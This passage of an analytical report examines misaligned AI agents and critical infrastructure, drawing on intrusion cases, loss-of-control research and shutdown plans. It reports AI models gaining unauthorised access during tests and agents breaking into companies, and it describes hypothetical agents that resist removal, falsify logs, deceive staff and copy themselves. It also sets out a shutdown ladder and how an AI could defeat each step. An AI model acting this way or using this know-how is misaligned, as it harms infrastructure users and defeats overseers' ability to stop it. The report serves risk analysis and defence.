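These numbers measure how many chances to intervene people have given up. The potential damage also depends on how much harm each action can do, whether the harm accumulates, and whether anyone can reverse it.

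Visa handles roughly 750 times as many payments as Fedwire, but a misaligned agent would do far more harm by misdirecting one average Fedwire payment than by misdirecting dozens of Visa payments. Suppose it could misdirect one in every 10,000 Visa payments, each worth $40. In two minutes it would take 95 payments, or $3,800, and most customers would get their money back. An average Fedwire payment is worth about $5.4 million and is final.

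PJM's 60 signals don't add up in the same way, because each one replaces the last. Together they can move only the capacity that plant owners have set aside. A slow process also gives people time to intervene, even when its controller updates often. In the earlier example of a water tank with a stuck sensor, a controller that updates every second would run about 5,200 times before the tank overflowed. Nobody could approve each calculation, but an operator would have 87 minutes to notice the problem and close the valve.

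The count can also understate a danger. One mistaken offer from Kinect Energy pushed Finnish electricity prices to their floor for hours. In the Iberian blackout, the grid collapsed 27 seconds after the first large disconnection, so a two-minute review would have been too slow.

A better measure is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI's effects on infrastructure security by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, proposes this measure. It includes the time needed to check the alert, work out what it means, get a decision, act on it and confirm that the action worked. If the response takes 20 minutes, a process that needs 87 minutes to cause harm is fairly safe, but one that needs 27 seconds has to rely on automatic protection.

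### How much did human intruders achieve?

People have been breaking into infrastructure for years, and their record shows how much harm access tends to produce.

| Attack | What the intruders gained | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Use of the operators' own controls | About 225,000 customers lost power for several hours |
| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | Valid credentials for sending payments | $81 million of an attempted $951 million disappeared |
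| Saudi petrochemical plant (Triton), 2017 | Access to the safety instrumented system | Two emergency shutdowns, with no injuries |
| Polish energy sites, 2025 | Access to control equipment at more than 30 wind and solar sites, and to a heating plant's computers | No loss of electricity or heat |

The Triton intruders reached the equipment meant to prevent explosions and toxic releases. Their tampering caused the safety system to detect an internal fault and shut down part of the plant. Investigators found the malware after a second shutdown. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges over the intrusion against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

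The safety system therefore failed as designed and stopped the process. But the intruders' own mistake exposed them. If their changes had worked unnoticed, the plant could have kept running without its last automatic defence, and nothing might have stopped the next serious fault. Triton is good evidence that access to a safety system doesn't make it easy to cause an explosion, but it is also evidence that a skilled intruder can reach separate safety systems.

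The attack in Poland took place on 29 December 2025, in cold weather. According to CERT Polska, the national incident response team, the attackers wanted only to destroy. They damaged equipment at the wind and solar sites, and the grid companies lost remote contact with the sites, but the sites kept generating power. At a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people, security software blocked a program meant to wipe the computers. CERT Polska concluded that the grid would have stayed stable even if all the wind and solar sites had stopped.

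In all four cases, the intruders sent commands that machines accepted, as steps 1 to 4 describe. The effects ranged from nothing customers noticed to a blackout lasting hours, and none came close to step 5. That should lower expectations of what one intrusion can do, though the sample is small and intruders may hold access they haven't used. In 2024, American agencies warned that a group linked to the Chinese state had kept access to some infrastructure companies' office networks for at least five years without disrupting them.

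Human attackers also hold back for reasons that might not apply to an AI. Governments fear retaliation, and criminals want victims who can still pay. A misaligned agent might have neither concern, but it might also have no interest in causing damage if its goal were, for example, a higher test score.

### What limits the gains?

#### Fixed rules

Most automation does only what its builders designed it to do. For an agent, controlling 1,000 relays is therefore not like having 1,000 human accomplices, who, unlike relays, could help it plan, keep a secret or take on a new job.

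An automated system that can perform only one action may still be enough for a misaligned agent if that action is the one it wants. For example, a thief could use a system that only makes payments. Simple systems can also combine in ways their owners didn't foresee, as when relays and data centres' protection systems together removed 1,500 megawatts of demand in Virginia. An agent might find such a combination, but would have trouble testing it without being noticed. The narrow range of actions available therefore seems to limit elaborate plans more than simple ones.

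#### Hard limits and separate safety systems

A valve can open only so far, a broker's software can refuse an order, and a safety system can shut down a plant even if the plant's main controller has been compromised. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 international technical report that covers the use of non-AI safety functions for equipment that AI controls. A fault in the AI model doesn't also disable a safety function that contains no AI.

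Software limits can be changed, however, and Triton's intruders targeted this layer. These limits also tend to apply to one action at a time, so software can sometimes get around them with several smaller actions, as in the earlier trading example. Physical limits are harder to get around. An agent with every password at a waterworks couldn't pump more water than the pumps can move. It could stop the pumps, though, and few physical limits prevent that.

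#### Differences between sites

Thapa and colleagues accept that AI can make it easier to transfer techniques from office computers to operational technology, but they say an attack still depends on knowing the equipment, the process and the site. Two waterworks, for example, may use the same controller for different jobs, and the meaning of a setting may be recorded only in an engineer's notes.

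AI weakens this protection by making plants easier to study, as it did for the intruder at Monterrey. Thapa and colleagues also point to shared dependencies. If many companies use the same model or supplier, one compromise could reach all of them, even if their pumps are different. But an agent can't learn just by reading about a plant whether a drawing is out of date. Differences between sites probably protect better against a coordinated attack on 100 plants than against damage at one of them.

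#### An AI's own need for power and chips

An agent that caused a lasting blackout could cut power to the computers it runs on. Data centres have backup generators, but these need fuel deliveries. Chips also eventually need replacing, and the factories that make them need electricity, water and skilled staff. An agent trying to keep running would therefore have a strong reason to keep infrastructure working until it no longer needed human workers.

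This argument assumes that the agent plans far ahead and cares about its own survival, but a misaligned agent might do neither. Its computers could also be outside the area that loses power. The grids of Texas and the eastern United States are largely separate, so an agent running in Dallas could survive a blackout in New York. An agent's dependence on infrastructure makes deliberate, worldwide destruction less likely, but it does little to prevent theft, blackmail or a local failure.

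### What do researchers conclude?

The most detailed account of how control could be lost comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and similar behaviour in AI models. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost, and two of those involved critical infrastructure. They sort events into three degrees:

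| Degree | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm, below about $1.4 billion, that is fairly easy to contain |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain, perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent harm to all of humanity, such as extinction |

If an AI repeated Knight Capital's $460 million loss, the incident would count as only a "deviation" by cost alone. Both infrastructure scenarios count as "bounded". In one, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery takes a long time.

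The scale is useful for distinguishing a brief disruption from a catastrophe, but it is less precise than it looks. Stix and colleagues rate each scenario for severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but use the same cost estimate for both. A short, expensive failure could therefore get the same rating as a long, inexpensive one. Both infrastructure scenarios also come from a single earlier work, so little has been written about this danger.

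Stix and colleagues center their argument on what they call a state of vulnerability, which society reaches when an advanced AI has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control. After that, either misalignment or a pure malfunction would be enough to trigger one. Since nobody can rule out every malfunction, they expect that most paths would eventually lead to a loss of control.

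Much of the argument depends on the word "eventually". Stix and colleagues give no probabilities, but suppose the chance of a trigger is 1% a year. The chance of at least one trigger over 100 years is then about 63%, by the same arithmetic as for break-in attempts at 100 plants. If safeguards improve so that the yearly chance falls by a tenth each year, the total never exceeds about 10%, however long society waits. The long-run risk therefore depends on whether protection can improve faster than AI's abilities and access grow. Stix and colleagues allow for this possibility, and describe holding the vulnerability in suspension through monitoring, emergency plans and limits on what an AI can do. For infrastructure, they recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions its task needs. An agent that schedules pump repairs, for example, could read the plant's records but not change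 its setpoints.

Thapa and colleagues worry more about people gradually losing the ability to use their control than about an AI seizing it. In their example, a grid operator keeps full authority throughout but lacks reliable information to base decisions on, because someone has tampered with a document that the operator's AI assistant relies on. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, and the operator, who is tired, accepts it. Other software then reuses the same false information, which spreads the error and delays the repair.

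The Iberian collapse shows that a grid can fail in seconds without AI in charge. Thapa and colleagues therefore draw too sharp a contrast between physical failures, which they describe as spreading over hours, and AI-related failures, which could spread at machine speed. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on failures that spread through AI. Of the sources they analysed, 157 dealt with new capabilities for attack or defence and only 23 with spread between systems. Their account of how such failures would spread is plausible, but nobody has yet measured how often this would happen.

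*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cautions against looking for a single part of the system that failed. Its example, which resembles the 1986 Challenger disaster, is a launch on a cold morning with a seal that couldn't cope with low temperatures. One can blame the decision to launch or the seal's narrow temperature range, and each view suggests a different remedy. An infrastructure failure involving AI could similarly combine an agent that pursued the wrong target with operators who had too few ways to respond.

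#### Gradual loss of control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, spending, taxes and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces these, institutions may have less reason to look after human interests. This could happen without any agent breaking into a system, and even if each replacement was sensible and someone approved it.

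The history of infrastructure gives this idea mixed support. Grids and banks have been replacing operators and clerks with machines for decades, and the machines still serve customers, which suggests that removing human sign-off doesn't by itself mean losing control. But people still set the limits, own the companies and write the regulations. Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI taking over those roles too, and earlier automation is weak evidence of what would happen then.

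#### Sceptics

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI would receive so much power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system would have to prove itself in less important jobs before anyone gave it a critical one, and that an AI that badly misread its goals would fail in those jobs first.

The controller at Yokkaichi fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description well, since it ran its two valves directly only after a long trial under human approval. An office agent with an engineer's password doesn't fit, because nobody tests it for a job they don't know it could do. Nobody had given the agents that broke into Hugging Face any access to that company. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about formal decisions to automate a plant, but their argument is less convincing for access that an agent acquires by accident or by force.

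### Misaligned, hijacked or mistaken?

Suppose an agent at a waterworks switches off a pump that a town needs. The machinery responds the same way whatever the reason, but the reason affects what happens next.

| Agent | Why it stopped the pump | What would probably follow |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | It was told to save energy and pursued that at the town's expense | It may do the same elsewhere, and might work around a restriction |
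| Hijacked | It followed instructions that an intruder had hidden in a maintenance report | It may continue until someone removes the intruder's instructions |
| Mistaken | It confused two pumps with similar names | It will probably accept a correction, but could repeat the error |

A limit on which pumps the agent can stop would help in all three cases. Better labels would help a mistaken agent, and checks on incoming documents would help against hijacking, but neither would do much about an agent that understood the situation and preferred a different outcome. That agent might also give a false explanation, so staff could easily mistake misalignment for an honest error.

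Real incidents can combine these causes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The instructions described the tests as a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the tests and the connection was real, so Claude was mistaken on that point.

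Anthropic doesn't treat that as the whole explanation. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It mentions a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The testers had connected that model deliberately, so a misconfigured connection can't explain that incident.

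### How misaligned are current models?

Incidents this serious seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as bad as the four. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four. In most of the transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything, so four in 481 million is not a useful estimate of how often a model would do so if it could.

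For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), those agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without people's knowledge. A few hidden agents on a company's computers would be a long way from controlling a power grid, but they would have obtained computing power without anyone's consent.

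In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. If they did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its confidence therefore rests more on the models' character than on its ability to contain a misaligned one. The company also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

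In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. They thought the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

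The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. The review may not stay reassuring, because models are quickly becoming more capable. If limited ability is the main protection, a more capable model with the same safeguards would be more dangerous.

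Anthropic's assessment also focuses mostly on how the company uses its models internally, and rates catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely. A waterworks or bank that ran an agent would be a customer. The agent's risk would depend partly on permissions that the customer chooses and the developer may never see.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to pass the tests. A utility that buys an agent has even less evidence, so it can't substitute a good score for limits on what the agent can access.

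## Could people take back control?

People have usually taken back control of infrastructure after a failure or an attack, but it has taken from minutes to months. They have to notice that something is wrong, cut off the faulty machine or intruder, run the service by hand and restore software they can trust.

| Task | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | FirstEnergy's failed alarms, 2003 | Almost an hour and a half |
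| Noticing | Intruders at Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Probably six months or more |
| Cutting off the machine | Knight Capital's trading software, 2012 | 45 minutes |
| Running the service by hand | Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | 3 to 6 hours until all customers had power |
| Restoring software | UK flight-plan system, 2023 | About 6 hours |
| Restoring software | UNFI's main ordering platform, 2025 | Up to ten days |
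| Restoring software | Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | More than two months |

Finding a careful intruder and rebuilding afterwards took the longest. Manual operation matters because it lets a company restore service long before it restores its software.

### The Ukrainian grid attacks

On 23 December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian power distribution companies within 30 minutes of one another. They opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations and 80,000 customers between 15:30 and 16:30. It had restored power to all of them by 18:56.

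The companies' control software was still infected, so crews went to the substations, switched the equipment to manual and closed the breakers themselves. SANS reported that all services were back within three to six hours. The software took much longer to repair, and NDTV reported that the companies were still running "under constrained operations" more than two months later.

A second attack, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, hit a single substation outside Kyiv. The capital lost about a fifth of the power it was using at that hour, according to UNIAN. Engineers at Ukrenergo, the national grid company, switched to manual control, began restoring power within 30 minutes and finished in about an hour and a quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Ukraine investigates possible cyberattack on power grid in Kiev*. A University of Plymouth blog puts the number of people affected at between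 100,000 and 200,000. The 2015 figure counts customers, who are often whole households, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Both outages were short by the standards of a bad storm. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the 2015 attack's effect on the national power system as low, though probably critical for the companies themselves. If the 2016 attack had worked as intended, restoring power might have damaged equipment and prolonged the outage for months, according to a later Dragos analysis quoted by Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek. Dragos also thought other safeguards might have prevented this. Quick manual restoration is therefore not always safe, because crews may not know what else an intruder has changed.

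### Norsk Hydro's weeks on paper

On 19 March 2019, ransomware locked computers at Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees. Hydro cut its plants off from the company network and refused to pay the ransom. Its smelters kept running with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium into products such as window frames needed computers to know what customers had ordered, and its output at first fell to about half. Staff worked from printed orders, and some retired employees came back to help run machines manually.

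Most of that division was producing at 70% to 80% of its normal rate after about a week, but some manual work went on for longer. Hydro published its first-quarter results more than a month late. It put the cost for the first half of 2019 at 550 million to 650 million kroner (roughly $65 million to $75 million), which was less than 1% of its sales in those six months.

By contrast, Colonial Pipeline stopped its whole 8,850-kilometre pipeline during the 2021 ransomware attack, and the US East Coast had fuel shortages for a week, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025). The two businesses are too different to compare their costs directly, but Hydro's customers clearly benefited because its workers could carry on without the software.

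### Is the ability shrinking?

People could probably take back control, although the evidence is indirect. Nobody appears to publish figures on how often utilities practise operating their systems manually, or how many of their staff could do it.

SANS warned soon after the 2015 attack that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand, as the Ukrainians had. Staffing is one reason. If a crew needs an hour to reach a substation and close its breakers, ten crews can restore 50 substations in five hours. A company that has cut its crews to four would need more than twelve hours. Automation makes such cuts attractive because a dispatcher can operate all 50 substations from a screen on an ordinary day.

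Retirement can also erode a utility's ability to operate manually. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2020 that about a third of water-sector workers would be eligible to retire within ten years. New staff can learn the same skills, but only if the utility still teaches them. When attackers hit American water systems in July 2026, some utilities switched to manual operation, so the ability has not disappeared, even among small utilities.

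In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators of automated systems lose daily practice but must still take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested for this loss of skill in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

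If control rooms are similar, a technician will remember for years how to close a breaker, but a dispatcher may lose the ability to work out which breaker to close first when the screens are blank. Drills that only test whether crews can operate the equipment would miss this loss. If AI displaces workers as Pendleton and colleagues expect, and takes over planning as well as switching, dispatchers will get less practice at this reasoning.

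### Functions with no manual version

Nobody can do the job of a generator's governor by hand, or authorise every Visa payment by phone. Britain's air traffic staff could enter fewer than a tenth of the usual number of flight plans by hand in 2023. When automation like this fails, operators either fall back on a simpler machine or provide less of the service.

A power grid's governors and relays are simpler machines that keep working without the control centre. The crews in Ukraine took over the work of the control centre's software, not that of the relays. If automatic generation control failed, dispatchers could partly replace it by phoning power plants and asking them to change output, but they would correct the frequency less often and less precisely.

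Card payments have weaker fallbacks. Some terminals can accept payments offline and send them later, but someone has to bear the risk that the customer has no money. Shops once copied a card's raised numbers onto carbon paper, which doesn't work for many newer cards because their numbers are flat. If neither method works, people need cash.

A misaligned agent could do the most lasting harm by interfering with these fallbacks. If it had changed the relays' settings as well as the control centre's software, sending crews to the substations would not be enough, and engineers would also have to check each relay.

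### Plans for running in isolation

Several governments now ask infrastructure companies to prepare to cut their systems off from other networks. In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, set a target that companies should be able to disconnect their vital operational technology (OT) from the internet and all other networks for three months while still providing critical services. They should also be able to rebuild those systems completely from offline backups, in case an intruder has already changed the systems.

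CISA launched an American programme of the same name, CI Fortify, in May 2026. CISA wants companies to be able to run safely in isolation for weeks to months and to practise switching to manual operation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026), CISA's Matthew Rogers described the programme as preparation for when cybersecurity fails. ComplexDiscovery reports that companies should assume that intruders already have some access to their operational technology (OT) and that outside connections will be unreliable.

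On 28 July, CISA (2026) announced more detailed guidance with Australia and other partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) gives an example of a plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company, which would cut connections in this order:

1. Remote workers' access to OT
2. Access to OT from elsewhere on the company's premises
3. All links between OT and other company networks
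4. Less important links to other organisations' OT
5. Everything else, leaving the vital systems completely isolated

The company decides beforehand what will trigger each step. This uses advance approval to take power away from machines, and it saves staff from arguing about the threshold during an emergency.

According to the guidance, isolation stops the automatic exchange of data with other companies, so people have to do that work. Some plants rely on the office network to set their clocks or check passwords, and would discover this only when they disconnected. The agencies therefore recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together and keeping the plan on paper. They also expect companies to compete for the same outside engineers, fuel and chemicals in a crisis. A waterworks that can run in isolation for three months in a test, with its supplier helping by phone, might not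 manage it when 100 others are calling the same supplier.

Full isolation may be impossible for companies with widely scattered sites or services that depend on the internet. The agencies advise such companies to strengthen the boundaries around what has to stay connected. Contracts and software licences can also be an obstacle, according to TechInformed, because a supplier may bar customers from repairing or running equipment on their own.

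CISA's programme is voluntary, and *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that the agency is rolling back services for critical infrastructure. Large utilities can hire their own experts, but a small waterworks with one operator on call will find it hard to plan and staff three months of manual running.

Isolation would work well against an AI agent that reached a plant from outside, or one that depended on a model in a distant data centre. It would not stop a model running on the plant's own computers or undo settings the agent had already changed. In those cases, the ability to rebuild is more important.

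### Cutting an AI's electricity

People might also want to stop an AI by switching off the power to its computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away. Grid operators can disconnect customers when electricity is short, but a rogue AI doesn't create a shortage. A court could eventually order a disconnection, but perhaps too late to stop the AI from copying itself elsewhere. If the AI could reach its own model files, and they totaled one terabyte, copying them over a connection of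 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes.

Colgan and colleagues place electrical disconnection last on a ladder of six responses, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

| Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Cut network access and cancel credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
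| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' computers |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has itself lost control |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet and data centre companies | Officials miss one connection, or lack clear legal powers |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI is using computers abroad |

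A capable AI could make several of these responses fail at once by deceiving staff, falsifying its records or interfering with the systems that would carry out a shutdown.

In the paper's example, a medium-sized company adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The original developer has no control over the resulting agent. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The company notices nothing because the agent falsifies its logs. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation.

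#### Why an order might fail

The paper identifies five reasons an order to cut power could fail. They include difficulty finding the agent, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. The agent is hard to find because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so it could be at any of many fairly small, inconspicuous sites.

To stop an AI by cutting its power, officials would have to disconnect the data centre from the grid and then stop its generators or their fuel deliveries. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when their grid connection was cut, according to Colgan and colleagues. In Virginia, the data centres that left the grid in July 2024 switched to backup power within moments. *Data Centers and Outages* (Gottlieb) reports that data centres ran on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025 after a fire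 at a substation in Loudoun County. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centres to use their generators so that homes would have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale (2026), *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*).

Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that can't quickly move to other computers. They accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order. So electrical shutdown would be useful only in a fairly narrow set of cases, even if Congress fixed the law.

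#### Would companies switch it off themselves?

In most cases people probably would take back control, and officials would not need to cut power from the grid to do it. A data centre's operator controls the generators as well as the grid supply, and can usually switch off one customer's servers while leaving the others running. Most operators would have strong reasons to cooperate if the FBI called about a customer's agent that was breaking into hospitals. This could work even in the Brown example. The company that runs the agent sees only false logs, but the agent's victims can see the break-ins and missing money, and can trace some of the traffic to the data centre.

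Developers are also building their own ways to shut down AI systems. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI overhauled its response system and now aims for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These procedures would resemble a chemical plant's safety instrumented system or the kill switches that trading firms use, and would save the time people need to agree that something is wrong. But they only work if the problem is detected, and OpenAI uses another AI to monitor the agents' written reasoning. Axios also notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so switching off one would not stop them.

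Colgan and colleagues accept that voluntary action is the better route. They call cutting grid power "at best a weak backstop", and turn to the courts only if companies don't act. The disagreement is over how often companies would fail to act. A company might doubt the evidence, fear lawsuits from customers or hesitate to switch off its most profitable product. The hardest case is an open-weight model on computers whose owner wants it to keep running.

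A proposed American law backed by Congressman Ted Lieu would also rely on companies. It would require a company to disable or slow down its own rogue model, DW reports, rather than use a physical switch. That would give a hesitant developer a legal reason to act. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out that decision. The developer in their example could receive such an order within minutes and still have no way to reach the agent.
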